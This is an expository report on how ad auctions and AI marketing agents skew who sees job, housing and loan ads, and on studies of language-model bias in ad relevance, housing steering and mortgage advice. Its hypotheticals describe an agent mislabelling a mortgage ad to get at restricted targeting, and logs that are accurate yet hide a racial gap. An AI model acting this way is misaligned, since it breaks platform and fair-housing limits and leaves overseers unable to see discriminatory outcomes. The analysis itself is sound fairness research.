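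The higher click rate among women is weaker evidence than it looks. If women cost more, the ad would win mainly the auctions for women Facebook predicted were especially likely to click, and those women would click more often than the average woman. A small survey helps, because the 152 men and women who looked at the ad rated themselves about equally likely to click on it. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rival bids suggestive rather than conclusive, because they could not observe the algorithm. Their Facebook test also used only one ad, so it cannot show whether other designs would give the same result.

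They then ran similar ads on three other platforms in the United States. Women received 44% of the impressions on Twitter, 41% on Google's display network (among users whose sex Google reported) and 14% on Instagram. On Instagram, women's clicks cost $1.74 each and men's cost $0.95, and men were about twice as likely to click. Price and predicted response may both have contributed to women's low share of impressions there.

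Tucker said in Scientific American's *Science Career Ads Are Disproportionately Seen by Men* that the problem would apply to any kind of product, including housing and insurance. This is a reasonable inference because the mechanism doesn't depend on what the ad offers, but the study did not test it or measure whether prices differ by race. Lambrecht and Tucker add that regulators would not have spotted the problem if the platform had published its code, because they would have found only an instruction to keep the advertiser's costs down.

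### Small budgets

Ali and colleagues found that identical ads reached mostly men on small budgets and mostly women on large ones. The price example can explain this. Keep the click rate at 2.4% for both groups and the second group's rivals 2 cents higher, and change only the lender's bid:

| Bid per click | Value of an impression | Auctions won, first group | Auctions won, second group | First group's share of impressions |
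|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10.00 | 24 cents | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| $5.00 | 12 cents | 67% | 50% | 57% |
| $3.00 | 7.2 cents | 27% | 10% | 73% |
| $2.50 | 6 cents | 17% | 0% | 100% |

When a platform bids on the lender's behalf, it can spend a small budget entirely on the cheapest impressions, which come mostly from the first group. As the budget grows, the cheap impressions run out and the platform has to bid more. A small lender's ad may therefore reach a more skewed audience than a large lender's, even if the ads and targeting are the same.

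The most expensive campaigns in the 2019 audit reached audiences that were under 45% men. That is close to the share of men among Facebook's American users, which Lambrecht and Tucker report as 46%. A large budget may simply have brought the audience closer to the platform's overall mix of men and women.

### Real differences in response

Suppose the two groups really do click 2.4% and 2.0% of the time. Delivery is still split 57 to 43, and a better model cannot remove the skew because the predictions are already accurate. Corpus and Koenecke, citing Baumann and others, point out that forcing equal delivery here would make the system perform worse even if its predictions were perfect. It can also lead to levelling down, in which the better-served group loses impressions and nobody gains. A paper by Baumann and colleagues, reprinted in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025), discusses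 this problem.

But which group responds more can depend on the response the advertiser wants. Corpus and Koenecke worked with a state agency that was advertising a website for people starting a business. The agency ran two campaigns on Google Search for 31 weeks in 2024, with identical settings except for the goal. It optimized one for clicks and the other for conversions, which it counted when a visitor clicked a useful link within the site.

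Among users whom Google labelled male or female, men received 55.0% of the impressions in the campaign for clicks and 48.6% in the campaign for conversions, although the agency used the same ad and targeting in both. Men clicked on the ad more often than women in the first campaign, while women were slightly more likely to convert in the second. Corpus and Koenecke could not confirm that these differences caused the change in men's share, because Google's system is closed to outsiders.

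### Learning about small groups

A platform needs responses to judge an ad, and responses from a small group accumulate slowly. To study the effect, Lambrecht and Tucker (2024), in *Apparent Algorithmic Discrimination and Real-Time Algorithmic Learning in Digital Search Advertising*, combined first names from Sweeney's study with common surnames and set up 865 Google campaigns. Each campaign showed the same ad, for federal government jobs, to people who searched for one particular full name.

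Few people clicked the ad, so once Google had enough data on a campaign, it gave the ad a low quality score and mostly stopped considering it for display. After six weeks, Google still treated the ad as eligible for 22% of the Black names but only 11% of the white names. The click rates, 0.53% and 0.56%, were too close to explain this difference.

Google estimated an average of about 4,600 searches a month for each Black name and 13,000 for each white one. By the end, Google had reported a quality score for 95% of the white-name campaigns and 74% of the Black-name ones. When the researchers compared names with the same estimated number of searches, race no longer made a significant difference. Rival bids explained only a small part of the gap.

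This may help explain Sweeney's finding, since an ad that Google would eventually reject can keep running longer on searches for a rarer name. As in her study, "race" here refers to the race of the person searched for.

Lambrecht and Tucker illustrate the harm with a group of 300 Black people and a group of 3,000 white people. If a platform must show a bad ad to 100 people in each group before rejecting it, a third of the Black group sees the ad, compared with about 3% of the white group.

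The study's data support only the narrower claim that the ad was more likely to remain eligible for Black names at the end of the six weeks. Over the whole period, white-name campaigns averaged 88 impressions and Black-name campaigns averaged 13. White names therefore got nearly seven times as many impressions, but by Google's rough estimates they had less than three times as many searches. These figures provide no evidence that a search for a Black name was more likely to bring up the ad over the whole period.

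Slow learning can also help a small group by keeping a useful ad available in searches about it. In a second test, the researchers advertised information about employment discrimination to people searching for "discrimination" together with the name of a religious group. After one day, Google had given the ad a low quality score for searches about Jewish and Muslim people, where it had appeared 18 and 20 times, and it was no longer eligible to appear in them. It remained eligible for most of the groups that few people searched for, where it had appeared no more than twice. It also remained eligible for the broader term "Christian", where it had appeared 25 times but had a higher click rate.

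Small samples can also lead a platform to drop a good ad. Suppose it judges an ad after a week, when it has shown the ad 1,000 times to a large group and 100 times to a small one. If the true click rate is 2.4% in both groups, the chance of getting no clicks is about 9% in the small group and practically zero in the large one.

### What happens in the next round

Early skew affects the data a platform learns from next, but the skew does not always grow. Suppose the lender still bids $5 and both groups actually click 2.4% of the time, but the platform initially estimates 2.0% for the second group. The rival value ranges from 4 to 16 cents for both groups.

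In one version, the platform learns from click rates. After each round, it moves its estimate for the second group halfway to the observed rate, so the estimate rises from 2.0% to 2.2%, then 2.3%, and so on. In the other version, it learns from the number of clicks. It always splits a total of 4.4% between its two predictions, according to each group's share of the last round's clicks.

| Round | First group's share if the platform learns from click rates | First group's share if it learns from click counts |
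|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57% | 57% |
| 2 | 53% | 61% |
| 3 | 52% | 68% |
| 4 | 51% | 78% |
| 5 | 50% | 93% |

When the platform relies on click counts, the first group supplies 57% of the clicks in the first round only because it received 57% of the impressions. The platform treats this as greater interest, raising its prediction for that group to 2.5% and lowering the other to 1.9%. The ad then wins 71% of the auctions for the first group and 45% for the other, so the next round of clicks is even more lopsided.

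An ad platform records who saw an ad without clicking, so its models can learn click rates and correct this kind of error. An advertiser that studies only its customer list can't do this, because the list leaves out everyone who never saw the ad. A retailer that uses such a list as the seed for a lookalike audience may repeat the mistake.

Learning from click rates also fails when the first estimate is too low. If the platform starts by predicting a click rate of 0.8% for the second group, it values an impression at only 4 cents and the ad never wins the auction. Nobody in that group sees the ad, so the platform gets no responses with which to correct its estimate. To get them, it would have to show the ad to some people it expects to ignore the ad.

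Skew that comes from prices or real differences in response will not fade either, because there is no error to correct. In Corpus and Koenecke's campaign for clicks, delivery leaned towards men throughout the 31 weeks. This suggests a lasting cause rather than an inaccurate early prediction, but does not show what that cause is.

### Fair parts, unfair whole

Two advertisers can each treat people fairly and still produce an unfair result together, as Dwork and Ilvento (2018), in *Fairness Under Composition*, proved. They start from a definition called individual fairness, under which people who are alike for a given purpose must have similar chances of the outcome. For any two people u and v:

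> |p(u) − p(v)| ≤ D(u, v)

Here p is a person's chance of getting the ad, and D measures how different the two people are for that ad's purpose, from 0 (no relevant difference) to 1.

For example, two people might be equally qualified for a job, so that D is 0 for job ads. An employer bids for both every time. A seller of household goods bids for the first person 60% of the time and the second 20% of the time, because the first buys far more. Both advertisers satisfy the definition for their own ads.

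But each page has only one ad slot, and the seller outbids the employer whenever both want it. The first person sees the job ad 40% of the time and the second sees it 80% of the time, although they are equally qualified. In general, a person's chance of seeing the job ad is:

> chance that the employer bids × (1 − chance that the seller bids)

Suppose an employer bids the same amount to show a job ad to each person, while a seller competes for the same ad space. If the seller bids more for some people than others, those people are less likely to see the job ad. The careers website in Lambrecht and Tucker's study may have been outbid for women in this way.

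Dwork and Ilvento proved that for any two purposes for which people differ in some relevant way, there are advertisers that are fair separately but unfair together. This holds whether an auction or some other rule decides between them when both bid. The theorem does not mean that every pair of fair advertisers will produce an unfair result, but Dwork and Ilvento expect it to happen often in practice.

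One solution is to choose between the advertisers at random before they bid. If the platform tosses a coin in the example, both people see the job ad half the time. However, the seller wants the first person only 60% of the time and the second only 20%, so when the coin picks the seller, the slot sometimes goes unfilled. It stays empty 20% of the time for the first person and 40% for the second, so the platform makes exposure to the job ad equal but shows fewer ads overall.

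Raising bids for a group that sees too few ads can hide the problem. Suppose sellers of household goods bid most for new mothers, and an employer notices that too few women see its job ads. It raises its bids for all women and wins many more auctions, but mostly for women without babies, because the sellers still outbid it for new mothers. Equal numbers of men and women now see the job ads, but new mothers see hardly any of them.

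The employer may not be allowed to collect data on who has children, so it could easily miss the gap. With a home loan, the gap could raise a separate legal question, because the Fair Housing Act protects familial status.

Dwork and Ilvento conclude that testing the parts of a system separately does not reliably show whether the whole is fair. A regulator could find no fault with the lender's targeting or with Meta's click predictions and still not know who sees the mortgage ad.

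### Does skew only reflect what people want?

Platforms can object that people see different ads because they have different interests, and for many products this is a good answer. Few people would want a seller of maternity clothes to reach as many men as women, and Dwork and Ilvento accept that differences in targeting are justified in that case.

Some definitions of fairness allow for such preferences. *Facets of Fairness in Search and Recommendation* (2020) describes envy-freeness, which requires every user to be content with the ads they get. *Multi-Category Fairness in Sponsored Search Auctions* (2019) applies it to the choice between categories, such as shoes and credit, and adds a rule that similar people must see a similar mix within each category. The nurse could get more shoe ads than her neighbour if she preferred them, but if the two were alike for credit purposes, any credit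 ads they saw would have to be similar.

According to *Individual Fairness in Advertising Auctions through Inverse Proportionality* (2020), requiring equal treatment in every category at once, regardless of users' preferences, can leave all users worse off than some unequal arrangements would.

When skew comes from prices, it doesn't reflect users' interest in the ad. Women who saw the science-career ad clicked on it more often than men did, yet the ad was shown to women less often. If Lambrecht and Tucker are right about the cause, this happened because shops would pay more to reach those women.

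Even when predicted interest causes the skew, a click is a narrow measure of that interest. The state agency's two campaigns offered the same website to the same public, but whether men or women appeared more interested depended on whether the agency counted clicks or conversions.

Applying a group's average to each of its members also makes interested people in the group with the lower average less likely to see the ad. Suppose the lender's auction includes 1,000 people from each group, and 24 in the first and 20 in the second would click if they saw the ad. The platform has these averages but cannot tell which individuals would click. With the rival value between 4 and 16 cents for everyone, it shows the ad to 67% of the first group and 50% of the second, so it reaches 16 of the 24 interested people in the first group and 10 of the 20 in the second.

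The predictions match the actual click rates, 2.4% of impressions in the first group and 2.0% in the second, so a check of the model would find nothing wrong. Yet equally interested people have a 67% chance of seeing the ad if they are in the first group and a 50% chance if they are in the second.

A platform that could predict clicks perfectly could show the ad to all 44 people who would click and nobody else. Delivery would then be 55 to 45, and a difference in interest can explain only that much of the skew.

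## What could a marketing agent add to the problem?

An auction can skew an audience only after an advertiser has chosen a goal, an audience and a budget. Software now makes many of those choices and some later ones, such as which applicants get a call from a loan officer. Press reports and companies' own web pages show fairly well what this software can do, but its effect on skew is still mostly inferred.

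### What the software does now

Meta's main automated product is Advantage+. An advertiser supplies a goal, a budget, a country and some text and images, and Meta's software determines who sees which version, where and at what price (Rijo 2026, *Explaining Advantage+*). In an Advantage+ campaign, the advertiser must let Meta divide the budget across the campaign, place the ads on any of its services and choose the audience, according to Meta's *Advantage+ Campaign Experience for Sales, App, and Leads*. The advertiser can still describe the people it wants to reach, but Meta treats the description as a suggestion. According to Rijo, only location and minimum age are firm limits in practice.

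Mortgage lenders have had less of this automation than shops because Meta restricts ads for housing, jobs and financial products. Under its *Special Ad Categories*, these advertisers can't target by age, sex or postal code, use lookalike audiences, or bid more for chosen groups. But Meta says it is now extending automated audiences to them.

Google's equivalent is Performance Max, which places ads across Search, YouTube, Gmail, Maps and other Google services. The advertiser sets the goals and budget, and Google's AI handles the bids, audiences and ads, according to Google's *About Performance Max campaigns*. It also handles attribution, working out which ad deserves credit for a sale. AdExchanger reports that from September 2026 Google is automatically moving certain older kinds of search campaign to another AI product, AI Max.

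Google and Meta also offer assistants that take instructions in plain language. In an example from Google's *Meet Ask Advisor, your new AI-powered collaborator* (2026), a seller types "find new customers for my hair care products", and the assistant fetches the product details and sets up a campaign. Meta's new tools can build a campaign through conversation and find an audience from a description, according to Meio & Mensagem's *Meta lança ferramentas e agentes de IA para anunciantes* (2026). Small businesses that used Meta's assistant paid 12% less per result, according to EMARKETER's *Meta expands AI business assistant to all advertisers*.

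Other agents buy ad space directly from publishers. The Ad Context Protocol, or AdCP, is an open standard that lets an agent find space, buy it, supply the ads and track their delivery. According to PPC Land, a purchase can contain several packages, each with its own ads, targeting and budget. IAB Tech Lab, the technical arm of the Interactive Advertising Bureau, has a separate framework for agents that buy and sell ads. The framework now supports buying on Meta, according to Winslow's *IAB Tech Lab Upgrades Open Framework for Agentic Advertising*.

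Agents also deal with people who have responded to an ad. Meta's *Conversations 2026* (2026) introduced an agent that talks to a business's customers on WhatsApp, and Google offers one that answers questions inside the ad. Mortgage lenders can buy software that ranks leads by how likely they are to end in a loan. A mortgage lawyer writes in National Mortgage Professional's *Marketing AI Is Where The Fair-Housing Bodies Are Buried* (2026) that AI voice agents also decide which callers reach a licensed loan officer and which go to a chatbot.

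### What a person still approves

Human control varies from tool to tool. Google says that Ask Advisor makes its suggested changes "with your approval" and that the advertiser is responsible for checking them. MediaPost's *Supply-Side Consortium Unveils Agentic Ad Protocol, Invites Ad Industry To Join* reports that a software consortium launched AdCP with a demonstration in which two companies' agents negotiated a purchase and a person then approved it. The IAB framework requires approval when spending falls outside set limits, according to The Desk (2026).

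| Tool | What a person decides or approves |
|---|---|
| Advantage+ | Goal, budget, country, text and images |
| Performance Max | Goals, budget, which conversions count |
| Ask Advisor | The changes it suggests |
| Outside agents on Meta | Whatever the account owner chooses to reserve |
| AdCP | Large campaigns and, for now, the ads themselves, according to AdExchanger |
| IAB framework | Spending outside set limits |

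Most of these checks concern money and content. A marketing manager can approve a $20,000 budget and a picture of a house without learning anything about who will see the ad.

Human checks may also become less frequent. Levitan and Patel suggest that an account owner start by requiring approval, then widen the agent's permissions as confidence grows. That confidence will presumably come from low costs and few visible mistakes, and a skewed campaign can have both. They also quote an executive whose company tested Meta's server on an account with 270 ads and received five recommendations in under five seconds. A person who approved recommendations at that speed would have little time to check them.

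### Around the loop

Our Cleveland lender's agent tries to bring in mortgage applications as cheaply as possible. It sets a goal for the platform, chooses an audience, writes a message, picks an offer and divides the budget. It then repeatedly measures the results and revises its choices.

| Step | How skew could enter | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Different people click and apply | Observed on Google Search; inferred for agents |
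| Audience | A list of past customers passes on its make-up | Observed in audits of lookalike tools; inferred for agents |
| Message | Copy drifts towards people who already respond | Effect of pictures observed on Facebook; drift inferred |
| Offer | Different people get different products | Inferred |
| Budget | Money moves to cheaper groups or platforms | Differences between platforms observed; agent's shift inferred |
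| Measurement | Reports leave out race | Observed on Meta; effect on agents inferred |
| Revision | The agent never returns to a group it gave up on | Inferred |

The lender wants applications but may get only a few each day, so an agent might tell the platform to aim for link clicks, which give faster feedback. In Corpus and Koenecke's test on Google Search, the campaign aimed at clicks reached a larger share of men than the one aimed at conversions. The lender might never notice the agent's choice.

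The agent also has to tell Meta whether the ad falls into a restricted category. If the agent entered "none" for a mortgage ad, it could use the age, sex and postal-code options that Meta withholds from lenders, at least until Meta's reviewers or software caught the mistake.

The lender may give the agent a list of past borrowers to show it who might borrow next. Suppose groups A and B are the same size around Cleveland, but 80% of past borrowers belong to A. If the agent chose an audience with the same make-up as the list, a member of A would be four times as likely to be in it as a member of B, even if both groups wanted mortgages equally. The lawyer in National Mortgage Professional makes this argument about lenders' closed loans and says most such lists are racially skewed, but gives no figures.

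Meta's ban on lookalike audiences for mortgage ads limits this problem but doesn't end it. A lender can still upload a customer list that meets Meta's rules. Meta is also extending a feature called Advantage custom audience to these ads, which lets its software show them to people who aren't on the list. Google's Performance Max accepts customer data as a "signal". In both cases, the platform picks the additional people by a method the lender can't inspect.

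An agent looking for new customers may instead use the same list to exclude past borrowers, and if most of them belong to A, the remaining audience will lean towards B.

Suppose a marketing agent chooses an ad's message by testing two versions on 1,000 people, 800 from group A and 200 from group B. Version X gets clicks from 3% of A and 2% of B, and version Y gets clicks from 2% of A and 3% of B.

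| | Clicks from A | Clicks from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version X | 24 | 4 | 28 |
| Version Y | 16 | 6 | 22 |

The agent keeps X and writes more ads like it, although the two versions would have tied at 25 clicks each in an evenly mixed audience. With Y gone, members of B are less likely to click on the remaining ads, so the platform predicts fewer clicks from them. It then has a reason to show them the ads less often, and the audience for the agent's next test may contain fewer of them.

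A marketing agent could change which offer each person sees. Performance Max can replace the web page behind an ad with one that better fits the person's search, and write a headline to match. Someone who searches for boots might then land on a shop's page for boots. But if a lender has separate pages for a cheap loan and a costly one, the same campaign could send different people to different loans. Davis+Gilbert's *Agentic AI in Advertising* (2026), a law firm's guide for marketers, lists "discriminatory pricing based on sensitive characteristics or proxies" among the risks when agents adjust offers on their own.

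**Budget.** Within a platform, an agent that moves money toward the people whose responses cost least repeats the price effect that Lambrecht and Tucker described. It can also move money between platforms. In Lambrecht and Tucker's tests, women received 44% of the impressions for a science-career ad on Twitter and 14% on Instagram. Buying equal numbers of impressions on each would have given women 29% of the total. If an agent found Instagram cheaper and bought four-fifths of the impressions there, women's share would fall to 20%, although neither platform's delivery had changed.

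**Measurement.** The agent judges its work largely by the results the platform reports. According to Rijo, since Apple restricted tracking on iPhones in April 2021, Meta has had to estimate many of the links between ads and purchases that it used to observe. If these estimates undercount applications from some people, perhaps because they apply by phone, an agent will judge those people to be poor prospects. An agent could check Meta's reports for skew by age and sex, but it would need another source of data to check for skew by race.

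Meta's business assistant now remembers what an advertiser tried last quarter, as Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Meta introduces new AI-powered tools at Advertising Week*. Suppose the lender's Spanish ads did badly last quarter because the application form was only in English. An assistant that remembered the result without the reason might advise against Spanish ads. If the lender followed that advice, it would collect no new results to correct the mistake, even after translating the form.

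### Ranking leads and routing calls

The leads a lender ranks have already asked about a loan, so those it never calls miss out on help they asked for.

Lead-scoring software typically learns from past closings, meaning inquiries that ended in a loan. But closings depend partly on what the lender did. Suppose the lender received 1,000 leads from each of two neighbourhoods. Its loan officers called everyone in the first and half the people in the second, and one call in ten led to a loan.

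| | Leads | Calls | Loans | Loans per lead | Loans per call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First neighbourhood | 1,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 10% |
| Second neighbourhood | 1,000 | 500 | 50 | 5% | 10% |

A model trained on loans per lead would score people in the first neighbourhood twice as high. If 2,000 similar leads arrived next month and the officers had time for 1,000 calls, no one in the second neighbourhood would get a call. That neighbourhood would then produce no loans, which would seem to confirm the scores. A model trained on loans per call would score the neighbourhoods equally.

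The same thing could happen with phone calls. A system that routes the most likely borrowers to loan officers and other callers to a chatbot might sort people by area code, language, voice or earlier contacts with the company. Callers who reach the chatbot may give up more often than those who reach an officer, and the system would then count them as unlikely borrowers.

The mechanism is plausible, but the case for it in mortgage lending is inferred. The lawyer in National Mortgage Professional reasons from how these products work and how lenders have treated applicants in the past, without measuring any scores or calls. A lender may have trouble checking because, according to the lawyer, the lender does not see how the model weighs the data and the vendor often refuses to reveal it.

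### A card or a loan

An agent that chooses the offer can produce a racial gap even when both groups see the ad equally often. In a hypothetical example, a company sells a standard credit card that earns it $100 a sale and a high-cost loan that earns it $150, and its agent decides which one to show each visitor.

The agent has sorted people into two segments, 1 and 0, using permitted data such as phone type and time of visit. For each segment, it estimates how often people buy each product, multiplies that by the earnings from a sale, and picks the product with the larger result.

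| | Card: buyers | Card: expected earnings | Loan: buyers | Loan: expected earnings | Agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment 1 | 1.0% | $1.00 | 0.9% | $1.35 | Loan |
| Segment 0 | 2.0% | $2.00 | 0.8% | $1.20 | Card |

Now suppose that 60% of group B and 20% of group A fall into segment 1. The agent sends all of them to the costly loan, although it has no data on anyone's group. If the groups are the same size, three-quarters of the people it sends to the loan belong to B.

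The agent shows people in segment 1 the loan because each loan sale earns $50 more than a card sale, not because they prefer it. Even in this segment, slightly more people would buy the card than the loan. If the company had told the agent to maximize the number of sales, everyone would have seen the card and the gap between the groups would have disappeared.

The gap appears only if a loan sale earns between about $111 and $250. Anywhere in that range, the split is 60% to 20%. Below it, the agent would show everyone the card, and above it, everyone the loan. A small change in the loan's profit could therefore open the full gap, even if the model and the customers stayed the same.

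With 1,000 people in each group, the agent's choices would earn the company $3,480. Showing everyone the card would earn $3,200, or 8% less. An agent told only to maximize earnings would have no reason to give up that $280.

The gap arises because the segments divide the two groups differently. The agent treats everyone in a segment the same way, so checking whether it treats similar people alike would not reveal a problem. Removing race from the data would not help either, because the data never included it. The example shows only what a profit-maximizing agent would do with these numbers. How often real customers and products fit this pattern is an open question.

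### Beyond the platform's own skew

The earlier paired-ad audits counted who saw each ad. If the company had run a single ad and let the agent choose the product afterwards, those audits would have missed the gap between the card and the loan. The ad could reach A and B in equal numbers while the agent sent three times as many people from B as from A to the costly loan.

An agent that works from the first ad to the last phone call can also let small gaps build up. Suppose members of A are 1.2 times as likely as members of B to see the ad, 1.2 times as likely to respond to the message, and then 1.2 times as likely to rank high as leads and to reach a loan officer. Multiplying the four gaps gives:

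> 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 × 1.2 ≈ 2.1

Members of A would be about twice as likely to end up talking to an officer. A compliance team that checked one step at a time would see only four modest gaps. The gaps could cancel out if some steps favoured B, but that is less likely when the same list of past customers guides every step. The build-up across steps is an inference. Separate staff for ads, leads and calls could also produce it, though they might not all work from the same data towards the same target.

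Agents can also search for new proxies faster than people can. Meta's 15-mile minimum radius covers about 700 square miles. Google's *Housing in personalized advertising* bans targeting by postal code but allows a circle with a one-kilometre radius, which covers about 1.2 square miles, a smaller area than many city postal codes.

An agent could place fifty such circles around Cleveland, compare the cost of an application in each and keep the ten cheapest. In a segregated city, those ten might cover mostly white or mostly Black neighbourhoods. A person could run the same search, but it would be tedious, and someone who knew Cleveland might recognize the pattern on the map. An agent can repeat the search every week with different combinations of place, time of day, wording and interests. Where race and cost are correlated, it is a strong inference that the agent would find a racial proxy this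 way.

The agent's explanation of its choice may not reveal discrimination. In the example of the card and the loan, its log might read, "Showed the loan because expected earnings were $1.35, against $1.00 for the card." That is true, and a manager who read a thousand such entries would find each one reasonable. None would show the gap between groups, because it exists only across many customers and the agent has no data on their race. Davis+Gilbert warns that regulators will ask what the AI decided and why, and a company could answer both questions from this log without revealing the gap.

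The language model inside an agent may also be a source of discrimination itself, since some laboratory tests have found that such models treat groups differently when they write or rank.

### Why an agent may be easier to control

A lender can test its own agent on invented customers before spending anything on ads, which no outsider can do with Meta's delivery system. It can give the agent two leads with the same income and loan request but different neighbourhoods, compare the answers, and repeat this with thousands of pairs. Davis+Gilbert recommends simulations of this kind, as well as changes to what designers reward the agent for.

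The lender can also tell an agent how to behave. The instruction "Show every visitor the card first" would remove the gap in the example, at a cost of $280. "Do not discriminate" probably would not, because the agent could try to follow it and still sort people by segment. Levitan and Patel point out that Meta's rules for outside agents would let an agency apply one set of limits to many accounts, but those limits govern what agents do and not the results.

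Auditors can learn more from many log entries together than from one at a time. Digiday reports that Swivel, which supplied one of the first AdCP agents, records everything its selling agent exchanges with buyers' agents and everything the agent creates in a publisher's ad system. If a lender kept an equally full record of its offers, an auditor could add estimates of each customer's race and find the 60-to-20 split. Outside auditors have no such record of Meta's auctions.

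These advantages cover only the agent's part of the process. A test on invented customers leaves out rival bidders and the platform's predictions, and Dwork and Ilvento proved that a system can be unfair even when each of its parts is fair. An agent could pass every test and still send its ads into an auction that shows them mostly to one group.

They also depend on who supplies the agent. The lawyer in National Mortgage Professional advises lenders to sign contracts that require vendors of lead-scoring and call-routing tools to provide outcome data and help with audits. Meta and Google do not negotiate such terms with an ordinary lender. If the lender uses Advantage+ or Performance Max, the same company chooses the audience, assembles the ads and runs the auction, and the lender can't inspect the agent or the auction.

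## Have AI models been shown to treat groups differently in such tasks?

No paper posted on the preprint site arXiv in 2025 or 2026 appears to measure, by race or sex, the results of a live or simulated advertising campaign run by an AI agent.

Two studies of AI in real marketing did not measure whether it treated groups differently. *Collaborating with AI Agents* (2025) ran ads made by human teams and by human-AI teams on the social network X, and compared clicks, costs and viewing time. *Selling in the Wild* (2026) tested an AI sales agent on real shoppers. The study's safety checks covered returns, cancellations, complaints, unsupported claims, unauthorized offers and pressure tactics.

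Simulations also leave open whether models treat groups differently. In *Can LLM Agents Price Competitively?* (2026), agents choose a product and a price for each customer, whom they know only by an ID number. The designers deliberately left out identity so that any failure would reflect poor pricing and not discrimination. *LLM-Based Multi-Agent System for Simulating and Analyzing Marketing and Consumer Behavior* (2025) uses language models to play the consumers, and warns against treating the results as evidence about real demographics.

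The closest evidence comes from tests of single tasks that a marketing agent might perform, such as judging an ad or recommending a loan. In most of these experiments, researchers give a language model the same case several times, changing only the person's race or sex, and compare the answers. They either state the trait outright or signal it with a name.

### Matching, writing and illustrating ads

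The experiment closest to ad delivery comes from Microsoft. *A Systematic Investigation of Bias in Large Language Models for Advertising Relevance* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested two models that judge how well an ad fits a search. One was GPT-4o, a general-purpose model, and the other was a version of the smaller Qwen-7B trained on 700,000 examples for this task. The researchers paired real ads with invented searches, such as one for jobs for males and one for jobs for females.

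Qwen-7B rated the relevance of an engineering job ad at 0.87 for males and 0.27 for females. For a nursing job ad, its ratings were 0.25 for males and 0.87 for females. GPT-4o's ratings followed the same stereotype.

The two models differed in how their ratings varied by sex and race. GPT-4o rated an ad for personal loans of up to $100,000 "good" all ten times for males and only "fair" all ten times for females, while Qwen-7B scored the ad slightly higher for females. Qwen-7B scored ads for luxury houses lower for Black people than for white people and ads for cheap houses higher, but GPT-4o rejected both kinds of ad less often for Black people than for white people.

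These figures are rough because Microsoft altered them before publication to protect confidential data. The researchers also selected the published GPT-4o cases for their large differences. Wording affects the scores too. Changing "young adults" to "people aged 22 to 35" raised Qwen-7B's score for the engineering ad from 0.37 to 0.89, nearly as much as changing "females" to "males" did. But changing "females" to "women" raised it only to 0.37, so wording does not explain the gap between the sexes.

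Wang and colleagues point out that real searches rarely mention sex or race. Their experiment therefore shows that the models associate certain ads with certain groups, but not how often this would change the ad a real person sees.

Other researchers have asked models to write the ads. Yilmaz and Ashqar (2025), in *Towards Equitable AI*, had ChatGPT write 1,700 slogans for financial products, aimed at 17 groups defined by sex, age, marital status, income or education, and found that the slogans emphasized different themes for different groups. Islam (2026), in *Who Gets Which Message?*, found a similar pattern in messages about climate change. Those aimed at men and young people were more assertive, while those aimed at women and older people relied more on warmth, care and tradition. Adding context to the prompt widened the differences.

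Both studies gave the model a target audience, so some difference in its output was to be expected. A warmer slogan also does not by itself deny anyone a loan. Neither abstract reports testing for differences by race.

A marketing agent might also choose an ad's image. *The Face of Persuasion* (2025) asked models which ad images were more persuasive, using sets of images that differed only in the race and sex of the person shown. Models that could see the images consistently preferred those with white people, often citing qualities such as elegance.

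This preference could combine with the platform's skew. If a lender's agent chose the pictures it judged most persuasive, it might choose white faces, and Facebook might then show the ad to fewer Black people, as it did in Kaplan and colleagues' audit. There is evidence for each step, but their combined effect is an inference.

### Recommending neighbourhoods

Liu, So and colleagues (2024) ran the first large test of steering by a language model in *Racial Steering by Large Language Models*. They sent 168,000 requests to GPT-4 for advice on where to rent or buy in the ten largest US cities where minorities are the majority, varying the home seeker's race, sex, sexuality, family status and source of income. GPT-4 steered people by race and pointed minority home seekers towards neighbourhoods with fewer opportunities. When a request gave no race, the recommendations most resembled those for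 white people.

*The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (Samad, Lam and colleagues, 2026) extended the test from GPT-4, now an old model, to seven others, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.7, which are also well behind today's best. The researchers work at the National Fair Housing Alliance, a civil rights group. They asked each model to act as an estate agent and suggest five zip codes in Chicago, Houston, Los Angeles or New York to a buyer who was described as Black, Hispanic or white, or whose race was not given.

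In Chicago, some of the buyers had two small children and wanted good schools, parks and a sense of safety and community. GPT-4o and Claude sent the Black buyers to mostly Black zip codes on the South Side, many of which scored low on income, employment and similar measures. They sent the other buyers, including those whose race wasn't stated, mainly to the North Side.

The results varied by model and city. When the request gave only the buyer's race, one model steered Black buyers towards Black areas in New York, a different one did so in Houston, and another did so in Chicago. In Los Angeles, three models did. Adding the buyer's preferences reversed the direction of the steering for two models in Houston.

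With so many comparisons, chance could explain some of these results, but probably not all of them. Testing seven models in four cities with three versions of the prompt gave 84 comparisons for Black buyers. Of these, 17 showed statistically significant steering towards Black areas, when chance alone would produce about two.

A newer experiment found almost no difference. In *Following the Preference, Missing the Optimum*, Lo (2026) invented 150 renters in New York City and gave each a pool of 120 real listings with known rents, sizes and commutes. Three 2026 models, two from OpenAI and one from Anthropic, picked listings for them. Lo then changed only the cues to the renter's identity, such as the name or the use of a housing voucher.

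Of 48 planned comparisons, 47 showed no significant effect. In the other, Claude found slightly cheaper homes for renters who disclosed a voucher. Another 105 comparisons, of the recommended homes' neighbourhoods, also showed no significant effect. The models did serve renters poorly. For 39% of recommendations, the pool included a home that was cheaper, closer to work and at least as large, but this happened about as often whoever was asking.

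The newer models were also given a different task, so this result does not show that newer models have stopped steering. They chose from a fixed list with firm limits on rent and commute, and Lo says the result does not cover open-ended advice. When the buyer asked for a home within a set budget and commute, Samad and colleagues also saw little steering, except in Houston. A request for "community" leaves a model more room to interpret the word differently for Black and white buyers.

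Marketing agents do both kinds of task. Choosing which of three approved loan offers to show is like choosing from Lo's list, while deciding which parts of Cleveland to advertise in is closer to giving open-ended advice.

### Recommending mortgages

Bowen, Stein and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs*, took 1,000 real mortgage applications and made six versions of each, pairing each race (Black or white) with each of three credit scores. They asked GPT-4 Turbo whether to approve each loan and at what interest rate. The model recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white ones, and suggested rates 0.35 percentage points higher. On an average loan to someone with weak credit, the higher rate would add about $35,000 in interest over 30 years. Eight models from three companies gave similar results.

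Lenders would rarely tell a model an applicant's race, so the researchers also tried weaker signals. Bowen, Price and colleagues (2026) gave these results in a later presentation of the same study:

| Signal of race | Approval gap | Interest-rate gap |
|---|---|---|
| Race stated | 8.5 points | 0.35 points |
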